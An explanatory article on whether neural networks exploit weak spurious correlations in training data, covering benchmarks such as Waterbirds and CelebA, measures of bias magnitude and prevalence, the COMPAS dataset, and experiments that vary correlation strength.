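# Do neural networks exploit weak biases in real data?

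## Spurious correlations, shortcuts and what "low bias" means

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that links a property of the input to the right answer in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. Neural networks learn by adjusting their numerical weights until their outputs match the answers people supplied. This process does not distinguish spurious correlations from patterns that hold outside the training data. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, the network may end up detecting grass instead of cows. Researchers have studied this problem mostly on datasets where the misleading pattern is very strong. Real-world datasets usually contain weaker or rarer misleading patterns, and whether networks exploit those too is a separate question.

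The standard example is a bird classifier trained on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land.

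The bird's shape is a core feature because it determines the label wherever the bird appears. The background is a spurious feature, which goes with the label in these images only because Sagawa and colleagues paired them that way. A network that labels an image "waterbird" because it detects water has learned a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that uses a spurious feature. The agreement rate, *p*, is the share of training images in which the background points to the right label. It is 95% here, and at 50% the background would predict the label no better than chance.

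Which features count as spurious depends partly on what people want from the classifier. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 machine-learning papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition. The most common objection, made in 44% of the papers, was that a correlation fails to carry over to new data, and the distinction between core and spurious features follows that usage. A correlation can be spurious in the statistician's sense and still be useful. Bell and Wang give the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon, so either one predicts the other fairly well.

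### Average error, log-odds and groups

Standard training changes the network's weights a little at a time to reduce the average loss over all images. The loss measures how badly the number the network outputs for an image fits that image's label. It is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right label.

The number is a log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "waterbird" divided by the probability of "landbird". Zero means the two are equally likely. When two clues are independent given the label, their log-odds add, which makes this the natural scale for measuring a clue's strength. In a version of the dataset with as many waterbirds as landbirds, a background that agrees with the label 95% of the time adds ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. At 80% agreement it adds 1.4, at 60% it adds 0.4, and at 52% only 0.08. A procedure that follows any fall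 in average loss can use even a clue that small.

Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on small groups. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists four groups in the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Researchers call the first two, where background and label agree, majority groups and the other two minority groups. A network that classified only 60% of waterbirds on land correctly, but made no other errors, would still have an average accuracy above 99.5% on new images with the same group proportions.

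Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the network does worst. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% average accuracy on test images (weighting each group by its share of the training data) and 60.0% in the worst group. The same network classified every training image correctly, so this gap could not be seen in its training accuracy.

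Worst-group accuracy depends on the training recipe as well as the data, so the 60% is not a fixed property of Waterbirds. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, also minimised plain average loss on this dataset. They tried many combinations of training settings, kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set, and reached 85.5%.

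Shortcuts cause errors under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it learned from. Without a shift, a shortcut can keep working indefinitely, and an ordinary test will not expose it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but those results could not show whether it relied on shape or position. When the shapes switched corners, its accuracy fell to chance.

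*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a harsher version, a dataset called ColoredMNIST. The task is to classify handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit agrees with the label only 75% of the time. The digit's colour, red or green, agrees with the label 80% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. A network with standard training scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data, while one given only greyscale images scored 73.0% on the test data. Colour was the better predictor during training, so minimising average loss required the network to use it.

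### Four claims that need separate evidence

When people say that a dataset is biased or that a model has learned a shortcut, they often run four claims together. For the bird classifier these are:

1. In the training images, the background goes with the label.
2. The network can recover the background from the pixels.
3. The trained network relies on the background for its answer.
4. That reliance causes errors in use.

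Each claim needs its own evidence. Anyone with labels for bird and background can settle the claim about the training images by counting the images and computing *p*, without training a network.

Whether a network can exploit a spurious correlation depends on the network as well as the data. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) point out that a greyscale network cannot exploit colour in ColoredMNIST, however strong the correlation. They also assembled a dataset of animals and plants from Asia and Europe. A simple classifier using the features of an already trained network could not predict the continent better than chance, so a correlation between continent and label would have been of little practical use to that network. The general test is to try to predict the spurious feature from what the network computes, as they did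 here.

A network may also recover a feature and give it little weight. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) studies repairs that change only a trained network's final layer, which weighs the features and produces the answer. Such a repair can succeed only if the network has already learned both bird and background in standard training, and its final layer puts too much weight on the background. After a good repair, the background can still be recovered from the network, but the answer depends on it less.

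A direct test of whether a network relies on the background is to change only the background and measure how much the output changes. Worst-group accuracy is a rougher measure, because a low score in a small group can reflect both reliance on the background and a bias towards the more common class. Waterbirds has more than three landbirds for every waterbird, so a network that favours "landbird" just because landbirds are common will also do badly on some waterbirds.

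Whether relying on a shortcut causes errors depends on where people use the model. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there, which helped its accuracy in the original hospitals. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, note that spurious features are not always harmful, since people use context too. They call a feature harmful only when it is enough to trigger the answer by itself, with no object of that class in the picture. Evidence about errors therefore has to come from data that resemble the setting where the model is used, including in how often the correlation breaks.

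### The range that benchmarks cover

Most of what researchers know about shortcuts comes from a few benchmarks. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2023) collects the training figures for five of them. The table also includes Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures, in the versions that pair each breed with one background.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Reported agreement in training |
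|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | low or high digit | colour | 80% and 90% |
| Coco-on-Places | animals and vehicles | background | 80% |
| Spawrious | dog breed | background | 87% and 97% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 95% |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | 95% |
| NICO | animals and vehicles | background | 96% |

So the usual range is 80 to 97%, but the CelebA entry is misleading. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and its entry is the share of blond people who are women. In the training set, that is 22,880 of 24,267, or 94%, according to the group counts in Idrissi and colleagues. Everyone else is split almost evenly, with 71,629 women and 66,874 men. Guessing "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man is therefore right for 55% of the images, or 71% if the two classes count equally. The same guessing rule, applied to backgrounds,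 is right for 95% of Waterbirds, so by this reasonable measure CelebA is a mild case, although it is one of the field's most popular examples of severe bias. Yet the standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

The other benchmarks have strong correlations because researchers built them to compare methods for removing shortcuts, and such a comparison needs a shortcut to remove. Bell and colleagues explicitly require that standard training on a valid benchmark should produce clear differences in accuracy between groups. That requirement is sensible for this purpose, but it excludes any dataset whose correlation is too weak to cause visible failure.

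Even work that varies the strength tends to stay at the strong end. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) uses versions of Waterbirds and CelebA graded from 70% to 100%. On the theoretical side, the main theorem of *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) concerns a correlation of maximal strength, and the paper lists the effect of correlation strength among the things that remain unclear.

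*Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared benchmarks with real datasets such as COCO, a large collection of photographs from the internet, and COMPAS, a set of risk scores for people convicted of crimes. In the benchmarks, the favoured combinations usually make up more than 95% of the examples. The biases in the real datasets were much weaker or affected far fewer examples, "yet still captured by models".

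A few experiments include weak correlations. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, varied the agreement rate from 50% to 100% in a digit task, then reversed the correlation at test time. Their linear classifier's accuracy fell progressively as training agreement rose. Bissoto and colleagues trained networks at eight levels between 52% and 80%, on the grounds that earlier research had left out low levels.

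### From low bias to low risk

In this literature, "bias" often means a spurious correlation in a dataset. "Low bias" can mean an agreement rate close to 50%, or a low score on one of three measures: how far the labels shift when a feature is present (magnitude), how many examples have such a feature (prevalence), or the average shift over the whole dataset.

A low bias figure for a dataset is not enough to conclude that a network trained on it runs little risk of learning shortcuts. The figure is calculated from the data alone and measures neither the network's reliance on the biased feature nor the resulting errors. The famous failures mostly involve strong correlations, which may suggest that weak ones cause small failures or none, but benchmarks with bias of 80% and above cannot confirm this. The risk depends largely on how quickly reliance falls as the correlation weakens, and on what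 the low figure is an average of.

A small average bias can come from a weak correlation throughout the data or a strong correlation in a few examples. In the first case, every photograph might show a bird against water or land, with the background predicting the right label 52% of the time. In the second, 4% of the photographs might carry a mark that always identifies the label, while the other 96% carry no clue. Using the mark when it is present and tossing a coin otherwise also gives the right label 52% of the time.

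## Measuring bias in a dataset: magnitude, prevalence and averages

A measure of bias has to separate how well a feature predicts the label from how many examples carry that feature. Otherwise, it can't distinguish a weak correlation across all photographs from a strong one in a few. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2024) introduced magnitude and prevalence for this purpose in *Towards Real World Debiasing*, an earlier version of *Rethinking Debiasing*. They calculate magnitude separately for each value of a feature, such as "water" for the background, and use a threshold to decide which values count towards prevalence. Their finding that real datasets have low bias depends largely on where they set that threshold.

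### Why the older measures mislead

Some earlier papers start from a label and report how often the feature accompanies it, which gives the 95% for Waterbirds and the 94% for CelebA. Others start from the feature and report how often the label accompanies it, which can give quite different numbers. In the Waterbirds training images, 98% of the birds over land are landbirds, but only 85% of the birds over water are waterbirds, because landbirds are so much more common. Wang and colleagues prefer to start from the feature because spurious features are usually easier to learn than core ones, so they are available early, while the network's decision rule is still forming.

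Neither percentage means much without the overall label shares. *Balancing the Picture* (2023) sorted the training images of COCO, a large photograph collection, by the gendered words in their captions. It labelled 30,541 images male and 11,781 female, and left the other 75,965 undefined. Men therefore make up 72% of the gendered images, so an object that appears with men in 72% of its gendered images has no gender bias. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) did not correct for the overall shares, and reported that 86.6% of the objects in COCO lean towards men, with an average score of 0.65. Against a baseline of 72%, an object at 65% leans slightly towards women. This comparison is rough because the baseline comes from a separate count.

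Wang and colleagues also reject conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the label remains once the feature is known. Suppose 80% of all photographs show landbirds, but 80% of the photographs with a boat show waterbirds. Waterbirds are far more common in the photographs with a boat, but the label is equally uncertain in both groups, so comparing their entropies does not reveal the bias.

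Finally, they object to using one figure for a whole feature. In most benchmarks, water and land (or red and green) are about equally informative, so a single figure does little harm. But in real data, one value of a feature may be strongly biased and another hardly at all.

### Bias magnitude

Wang and colleagues define bias magnitude as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the two distributions are the label shares in the whole dataset and the label shares among examples with feature value *a*. For each label *y*, one divides the overall share by the share among examples with *a* and takes the natural logarithm. The magnitude is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the overall shares:

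magnitude(*a*) = Σ P(*y*) · ln [ P(*y*) / P(*y* | *a*) ]

The result is zero if the label shares are the same with and without the feature, and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

The formula also gives a difference in training loss. Predicting labels for the whole dataset with the label shares that hold over water leads to a higher average loss than predicting them with the overall shares, and the difference is the bias magnitude of "water".

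KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Wang and colleagues put the overall distribution first. Reversing the order gives the amount by which a predictor's loss falls, on examples with the feature, when it starts using that feature. This is closer to what a network can gain from a shortcut, and its average over all examples is the mutual information between feature and label.

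With two equally common labels, the formula of Wang and colleagues reduces to −½ ln(4*p*(1−*p*)), where *p* is the agreement rate. It gives these values:

| Agreement rate | Log-odds | Magnitude (nats) | Magnitude in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
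| 100% | infinite | infinite | 0.69 |

For weak biases, the order makes almost no difference. Magnitude shrinks much faster than log-odds as the agreement rate approaches 50%, because halving the distance from 50% halves the log-odds but divides the magnitude by about four. A 95% clue has about 15 times the log-odds of a 55% clue and 165 times its magnitude. Using magnitude to judge how much a clue can influence a classifier therefore underestimates weak clues.

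The infinite value in the bottom row also causes a practical problem. A feature value that occurs in only one example predicts that example's label perfectly, so its measured magnitude is infinite. Even ten examples are too few for a reliable estimate. If the labels are balanced and unrelated to the feature, at least eight of the ten will still share a label about 11% of the time, which gives a measured magnitude of at least 0.22.

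### Prevalence in real datasets

Wang and colleagues calculate bias prevalence by adding up the shares of all feature values whose magnitude exceeds the threshold. They call examples without any such value bias-neutral. At a threshold of 0.1, which they considered low, the existing benchmarks had a prevalence of 1, so every example carried a biased feature value. Prevalence was 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS, the dataset of criminal risk scores.

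The COCO figure of 0.08 covers only one pair of properties, gender and skateboards. For the gender bias in COCO, Wang and colleagues cite *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (2020), which also took gender from the captions. The biased feature value must be the presence of a skateboard, since men and women each appear in more than 8% of the images. Other objects may also be associated with one gender, so the share of images with at least one biased object is at least 0.08 and may be higher.

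A threshold of 0.1 is also stricter than it sounds, because with balanced labels a feature has to predict the right label about 71% of the time to reach it. If every example in a dataset has a feature that agrees with the label 55% of the time, the magnitude is 0.005 for every example and the prevalence is zero.

COMPAS shows that this matters in real data. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives counts for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the COMPAS software had scored before trial for their risk of reoffending. Applying the magnitude formula to those counts, and to the group counts for Waterbirds and CelebA in *Mind the GAP* and in Idrissi and colleagues, gives the following:

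| Dataset and label | Feature value | Share of examples | Share with the label (overall) | Magnitude (nats) | Above 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, waterbird | water | 26% | 85% (23%) | 0.96 | yes |
| Waterbirds, waterbird | land | 74% | 2% (23%) | 0.43 | yes |
| CelebA, blond | woman | 58% | 24% (15%) | 0.03 | no |
| CelebA, blond | man | 42% | 2% (15%) | 0.18 | yes |
| COMPAS, medium or high risk | Black | 51% | 59% (46%) | 0.03 | no |
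| COMPAS, medium or high risk | white | 34% | 35% (46%) | 0.03 | no |

Waterbirds has a prevalence of 1, as Wang and colleagues reported for benchmarks. The usual CelebA task has only 0.42, and the value that passes the threshold is "man", because hardly any of the men are blond. (Wang and colleagues used a different CelebA task, with heavy make-up as the label.)

In COMPAS, neither Black nor white defendants pass the threshold. The reported prevalence of 0.15 cannot include either group, because each makes up far more than 15% of the data. It matches the 14.7% of defendants in all other groups combined. The bias against Black defendants, which made the dataset famous, is therefore not counted in that prevalence.

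That bias is substantial in everyday terms. The software rated 59% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, against 35% of white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, ProPublica found that 45% of Black defendants had received these ratings, against 23% of white defendants. Yet the magnitude for Black defendants is only 0.033 nats, about the same as for a 63% agreement rate with balanced labels. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.02 would include both large groups and raise the prevalence from 0.15 to at least 0.85.

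The magnitude formula also does not show whether a feature is spurious. Race and risk score may be linked partly through criminal records, which the score is supposed to reflect. ProPublica's adjustment for earlier offences, age, gender and later reoffending reduced the racial gap but did not remove it. Someone has to decide in advance which features should not count, and then label them in the data.

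### Why strong biases rarely cover a whole dataset

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect low prevalence outside benchmarks. They consider two labels and a feature with two values, such as a skateboard being present or absent. The label shares in images with and without a skateboard, weighted by group size, must average to the overall shares. If skateboards are rare, the label shares in the few images that contain one can differ greatly from the overall shares, while those in the many other images can differ only slightly.

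Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of images of men and women, 5% of the images contain a skateboard, and 95% of those show men. Men's share of the skateboard images is 45 percentage points higher than their share of the whole dataset. In the remaining images, women's share is higher than their overall share by 45 × 0.05/0.95, or 2.4 points. The presence of a skateboard has a magnitude of 0.83 nats and its absence about 0.001. Only the skateboard images exceed a threshold of 0.1, so the prevalence at that threshold is 0.05.

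Both values of a feature can be strongly biased only if the feature is about as common as the label it goes with. Wang and colleagues prove this on a simpler scale, which divides the shift in the label's share by the largest shift possible. With balanced labels, an agreement rate of 55% scores 0.1 on that scale and 95% scores 0.9. If both feature values must score above a threshold of 0.9, each has to occur in between 47% and 53% of the examples. The feature's share has to equal the label's exactly only as the threshold approaches 1. At a threshold of 0.1, a feature value can occur in 9% to 91% of the examples, so requiring only a weak bias barely limits how common the feature can be.

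Even when a feature is exactly as common as its label, the magnitude and prevalence of the bias can change as the label becomes rarer, while the score on the simpler scale stays the same. For example, if a feature scores 0.9 on that scale and the feature and label each occur in half the examples, each feature value has a magnitude of 0.83 nats. If they each occur in 5% of the examples, the magnitude is 2.04 nats for the presence of the feature and 0.07 nats for its absence. At a threshold of 0.1 nats, the prevalence drops from 1 to 0.05.

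Many features and labels in collected data are unevenly distributed, which is a good explanation of why strong biases seldom affect every example. But it gives no reason to expect weak biases to be similarly limited. In COMPAS, for example, race is a weak bias that affects most of the data.

### The evidence that models pick up such biases

Wang and colleagues found it "surprising" that models pick up a bias as weak as the one in COMPAS. They cite *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence* (Li and Liu, 2022) for this, a paper about repairing unfair classifiers. Li and Liu trained logistic regression and small neural networks on COMPAS and compared the outputs for white and non-white people. Their measures included the gap in the share of people who received a positive prediction, and the same gap among only those whose true label was positive. Li and Liu then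 gave some training examples less weight and retrained, which in most cases narrowed the gaps without reducing accuracy.

This only weakly supports the remark. If the positive label is more common in one group, even a perfect classifier will predict it more often for that group. Gaps in predictions can also arise from other inputs that differ between the groups, such as age or criminal history. Li and Liu did not test reliance directly, which would have meant changing only a person's recorded race, and they did not vary the strength of the bias.

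Li and Liu may not have studied the same bias as Wang and colleagues, who measured bias in the risk scores. In Li and Liu's version of the data, 60.9% of white and 51.8% of non-white people have the positive label. In ProPublica's counts, 61% of white and 52% of non-white people did not reoffend, while 65% and 48% had a low risk score. Li and Liu describe the task as predicting a risk score, but the close match with the reoffending figures suggests that their models learned to predict reoffending.

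*Men Also Like Shopping* has somewhat better evidence, for COCO. A trained model's predictions were more skewed by gender than the training data, by an average of 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. For objects with a training score above 0.7, the average increase was 0.081. Some of this could come from a model that predicts "man" in uncertain cases simply because men are more common. The remark by Wang and colleagues may well be true, but testing it requires experiments that set the strength of the correlation and then measure how much the model relies on it.

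### Two datasets with the same average

Averaging the magnitude over all examples gives a single bias figure for a whole dataset. For example, two datasets might each have 100,000 bird photographs, with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds.

In one set, every background agrees with the label 55% of the time. Every photograph then has a magnitude of 0.005 nats, so the average magnitude is also 0.005 nats.

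In the other set, the backgrounds are uninformative, but 605 photographs carry one of two small marks, one for waterbirds and the other for landbirds. The two marks are equally common, and each is correct in 95% of the photographs that carry it. The marked photographs have a magnitude of 0.83 and all the others have zero. Only 0.6% of the photographs are marked, so the average is again 0.005.

These are very different training sets. The background disagrees with the label in 45,000 photographs, so many examples count against a background shortcut, while the marks disagree with it in only about 30. At a threshold of 0.1, prevalence is zero for the set with the mild bias everywhere and 0.006 for the set with the marks. Prevalence therefore separates the two sets, but it does not register the widespread bias.

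Whether two datasets are "equally biased on average" also depends on what is averaged, so the claim is incomplete without the scale. With the two distributions in the reverse order, a mark that is right 95% of the time matches the 55% background if it appears on about 1% of the photographs. With plain agreement rates it must appear on 11%, since 95% agreement on those photographs and 50% on the rest give 55% overall. The perfect mark on 4% of photographs matched a 52% background by agreement rate, but its average is infinite in the order that Wang and colleagues use. In the reverse order its average is 0.028 nats, about 35 times that of the 52% background.

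### Can a weak bias be widespread?

Wang and colleagues built artificial datasets for testing debiasing methods and sorted them by whether the bias had high or low magnitude and high or low prevalence. They left out the combination of low magnitude and high prevalence because, they wrote, high magnitude is a precondition for high prevalence, so such datasets "do not exist".

This follows from their definition rather than from the data, since an example adds to the prevalence only if its feature value passes the magnitude threshold. The photographs with the 55% background have a weak bias in every example. Their prevalence is 0 at a threshold of 0.1 and 1 at any threshold below 0.005.

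The same problem affects the paper's own test data. The set labelled low in both magnitude and prevalence has ten classes and ten feature values, and each value goes with its own class 50% of the time instead of the 10% expected by chance. Each of the ten values therefore has a magnitude of 0.37 nats. At the threshold of 0.1 that Wang and colleagues applied to COCO and COMPAS, this "low prevalence" dataset would have a prevalence of 1.

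The test set's bias is also about eleven times the magnitude of the bias for Black defendants in COMPAS, the dataset whose distribution inspired it. Results on this test set therefore apply to a considerably stronger bias than the one it was meant to imitate. Listing the magnitude and the share of examples for each feature value, without a threshold, would have made the difference clear.

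## Models trained on weak correlations that run through the whole dataset

Bissoto and colleagues tested weak correlations most directly, by adding a coloured square to every training image and controlling how often its colour agreed with the label. Agreement ranged from 52% to 80%, in steps of four percentage points. The networks used the colour, and its effect grew steadily with the agreement rate. They also learned the core features and did well on images that had no square.

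### The coloured squares

Bissoto and colleagues made nine two-class tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One task was to tell constructions from insects, and another was to tell vehicles from green goods. Each task had 2,400 training images. At 70% agreement between the class and the colour of a square in the image, for example, 70% of the images in one class had a blue square and 30% had a red one, and the other class had the reverse.

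The square covered about 8% of the image, and its hue varied slightly from image to image. It appeared at a random place along the border so that it did not hide the object. For each setting, Bissoto and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, from scratch.

They then tested the networks under four conditions: squares in the trained colours, paired with the same classes as before; squares in those colours with the pairing changed; squares in new colours; and no squares. They also ran each test on unfamiliar kinds of object. For instance, a network that had learned "flowers" from orchids, poppies and roses might have to recognise sunflowers and tulips.

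The score was the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random image of one class above a random image of the other, so 50% is chance. Bissoto and colleagues found that performance changed linearly with the agreement rate when they plotted it on the logit scale, which converts a percentage to log-odds. The table shows how steep the lines are for the ImageNet tasks, but not whether they rise or fall.

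| Squares in the test images | Slope, familiar kinds of object | Slope, unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained colours, same pairing | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| Trained colours, pairing changed | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| None | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| New colours | 0.14 | 0.08 |

As training agreement rose, performance improved on images with the same pairing and worsened on images with the changed one. Both slopes were about nine times as steep as those for images with no square or a square of a new colour. The networks therefore relied on the particular colours they had seen in training.

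The slopes were 10 to 16% smaller when the objects were unfamiliar, although Bissoto and colleagues had expected networks to rely more on the squares in that case. The difference is modest and the slopes have no margins of error, so this is weak evidence that unfamiliar objects reduce reliance on the squares.

### What the networks learned besides the colour

The networks' performance hardly changed when the square disappeared, though it should have collapsed if they had learned the colour instead of the object. Networks trained at 80% agreement recognised objects without squares almost as well as networks trained at 52%. Standard training had taught them both the colour and the object, and retraining only the final layer can repair a shortcut only if the network has learned both.

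This result holds for agreement of up to 80%. At that level the colour is still wrong for 480 of the 2,400 training images, so a network that ignores the object has a high training loss. At 99% agreement, the colour would be wrong for only 24 images, and the experiment does not show what the networks would learn then.

Which test is relevant also depends on whether the cue can be absent in use. A coloured square can be left out, but every photograph has some background and every chest X-ray comes from a patient of some sex. For these features, the relevant test is the one with the changed pairing, where the networks did worse. Testing on images without the cue would miss the shortcut.

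### Are low biases "the most problematic"?

Bissoto and colleagues put this finding under the heading that low biases are "the most problematic", but their own straight line implies that any single feature has less effect when its bias is low. If the effect is zero at 50% agreement, then at 52% it is about a fifteenth of its size at 80%, or about a seventeenth if agreement is measured in log-odds instead of percentage points.

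Suppose a network weighs its evidence correctly, the classes are balanced, and the colour and the object are independent clues. A misleading colour can then reverse the network's answer only if the object alone supports that answer with a probability below the colour's agreement rate. A colour that agrees with the class 52% of the time can therefore reverse only answers that were already close to 50/50, while one that agrees 80% of the time can reverse an answer that the object supports with 75% probability. The harm from a weak cue depends on how many images are that uncertain.

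The main argument for studying weak correlations that run through a whole dataset is that they are hard to detect. Most methods for removing shortcuts need people to label the spurious feature, and Bissoto and colleagues argue that nobody can label every subtle correlation in a dataset. They also warn that many weak biases might combine. Both concerns are reasonable, but each of the artificial tests had only one planted cue, so the tests provide no evidence about combinations.

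The evidence is also stronger for the range as a whole than for 52% itself. At 52%, the colour is right for 1,248 images and wrong for 1,152. Colouring the squares by coin toss would produce a dataset at least this unbalanced about 5% of the time. The experiment had no 50% setting for comparison, and a line fitted through eight levels cannot establish the effect at the lowest one. But the coin-toss calculation also means that any dataset of this size with enough irrelevant features will contain correlations of around 52% by chance.

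The design probably makes weak cues look more important than they usually are. A network can easily pick up a patch of colour on the border of every image, even if its hue and position vary somewhat. (Bissoto and colleagues report that the size of the square made little difference.) Also, 2,400 images is a small number for learning to recognise objects from scratch, so the network remains unsure about many images, and the colour can decide its answer on those.

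### Skin lesions with squares and with real artefacts

A second experiment partly addresses the concern about training. Bissoto and colleagues added the same kind of squares to HAM10000, a collection of skin images, and trained networks to tell melanoma from benign lesions. This time they had 6,128 training images and started from networks already trained on ImageNet. As before, performance depended on the agreement rate when the trained colours were present and was stable when they were absent. This pattern persisted when they changed the performance measure, and when they used Sagawa and colleagues' method, which concentrates training on the worst-performing group.

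Their third experiment used artefacts that doctors and cameras leave in real images. Some of the researchers had earlier labelled seven kinds in ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin images: dark corners, rulers, hair, ink markings, gel bubbles, gel borders and patches. They used the labels to build "trap sets", which divide the images so that the artefacts correlate with opposite diagnoses in training and testing. For example, most malignant lesions with dark corners might go into the training set and most benign ones with dark corners into the test set. A network that associates dark corners with cancer then does badly on the test.

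An optimisation procedure searches for the division that separates the two sets most strongly. Mixing this division with a random one gives intermediate levels of bias, on a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (the full trap). Using results from an earlier study with ResNet-50, a deeper network, Bissoto and colleagues again found that performance rose on images with the training bias and fell on the trap test. The effect also appeared in the lower half of the scale. Performance stayed stable on two outside collections of skin images, where the artefacts had different biases.

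This is evidence that the pattern is not limited to coloured squares, but it doesn't show much about how strong a real correlation has to be for a network to exploit it. The scale from 0 to 1 is not an agreement rate, so a level of 0.5 cannot be matched to any of the square experiments. All seven artefacts can also shift together. The trap sets create bias by moving images between training and testing, which also changes the images in each set, so some of the change in performance could come from easier or harder lesions.

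### Larger training sets

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, varied agreement from 50% to 100% on standard image datasets, with 20 runs per setting. Their cue was colour inversion, which makes an image look like a photographic negative. They asked whether the networks exaggerated the correlation. If 60% of the inverted test images belong to one class, a network that puts 65% of them in that class has amplified the bias.

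The networks did not amplify the bias at 50%, but they consistently did at intermediate levels. The amplification generally grew with the correlation until the correlation was nearly perfect. This happened on both Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs of objects and animals). The test images had the same correlation as the training images, so the shortcut was visible in the predictions even without a distribution shift.

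Amplification is a conservative measure of reliance. A network can use the inversion in its decisions and still give each class the right share of inverted images, in which case amplification is zero.

Hall and colleagues also trained on subsets of CIFAR-100, starting at a tenth of the data. Beyond a certain size, adding data reduced amplification, which supports the suspicion that small training sets exaggerate the problem. But amplification was also lower with very small sets. They suggest that a network with so few examples fits chance patterns in the sample and fails to learn even the planted bias. So it is unclear how the results of Bissoto and colleagues would change with more images.

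Relying on a weak cue does not always reduce accuracy. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) found that some relatively small amounts of training bias improved accuracy on a test set without the bias. The paper conjectures that the easy pattern guides training towards a better solution, and that the bias becomes harmful once it overpowers the core features.

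### Faces and medical scans

Few experiments with natural features go below 60% agreement. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) pairs blond hair with gender in CelebA and fluid around the lungs with sex in chest X-rays. Its training sets of 10,000 images have agreement levels of 99.5%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. Worst-group accuracy improved as agreement fell.

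The paper also compares the image regions that matter to the network with those that matter to a gender or sex classifier, after allowing for regions that a network trained on balanced data uses too. This overlap shrank as the correlation weakened. For X-rays it moved towards zero, and for faces it became negative. Both measures therefore point to a gradual decline in reliance. (The face results at 70% and 60% are less certain, because the design calls for 1,500 and 2,000 photographs of blond men and only 1,374 were available.)

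Reliance on gender fell even though gender remained almost as easy to recover from the network's internal features. A simple classifier could predict gender from the features of a ResNet-50 trained on faces, and its AUC was 0.982 at 99.5% agreement and 0.972 with balanced data.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) found a much less gradual pattern in two of their three tasks. They trained networks with and without various protections against shortcuts, then tested them on data where the correlation was reversed. When the task was to classify digits and the cue was stroke thickness, the protections didn't help substantially until agreement exceeded 85%. For retinal scans with an artificial noise pattern, gains appeared at around 90%. But when the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the cue was the patient's sex,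 several methods already helped at 70 to 85%.

These thresholds measure reliance only indirectly. A protected network may do no better than an ordinary one either because the ordinary one barely uses the cue or because the protection does not work. Müller and Berens also trained every network except the adversarial ones to predict the cue as a second task, which may have made the cue easier to use.

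The difference between the tasks makes sense because the ordinary network was uncertain about fewer answers on the digits, so a cue had fewer to change, even though stroke thickness was easier to recognise than sex. With 95% agreement in training, the network had an AUC of 96% on the original digit test but only 79% on the original X-ray test.

The choice of scale may also explain part of the contrast with Bissoto and colleagues, who used the logit scale. On that scale, a fall in AUC from 98% to 97% counts about as much as a fall from 60% to 50%. On an easy task, a weak correlation can therefore have a regular effect in log-odds but barely change the percentages that Müller and Berens reported.

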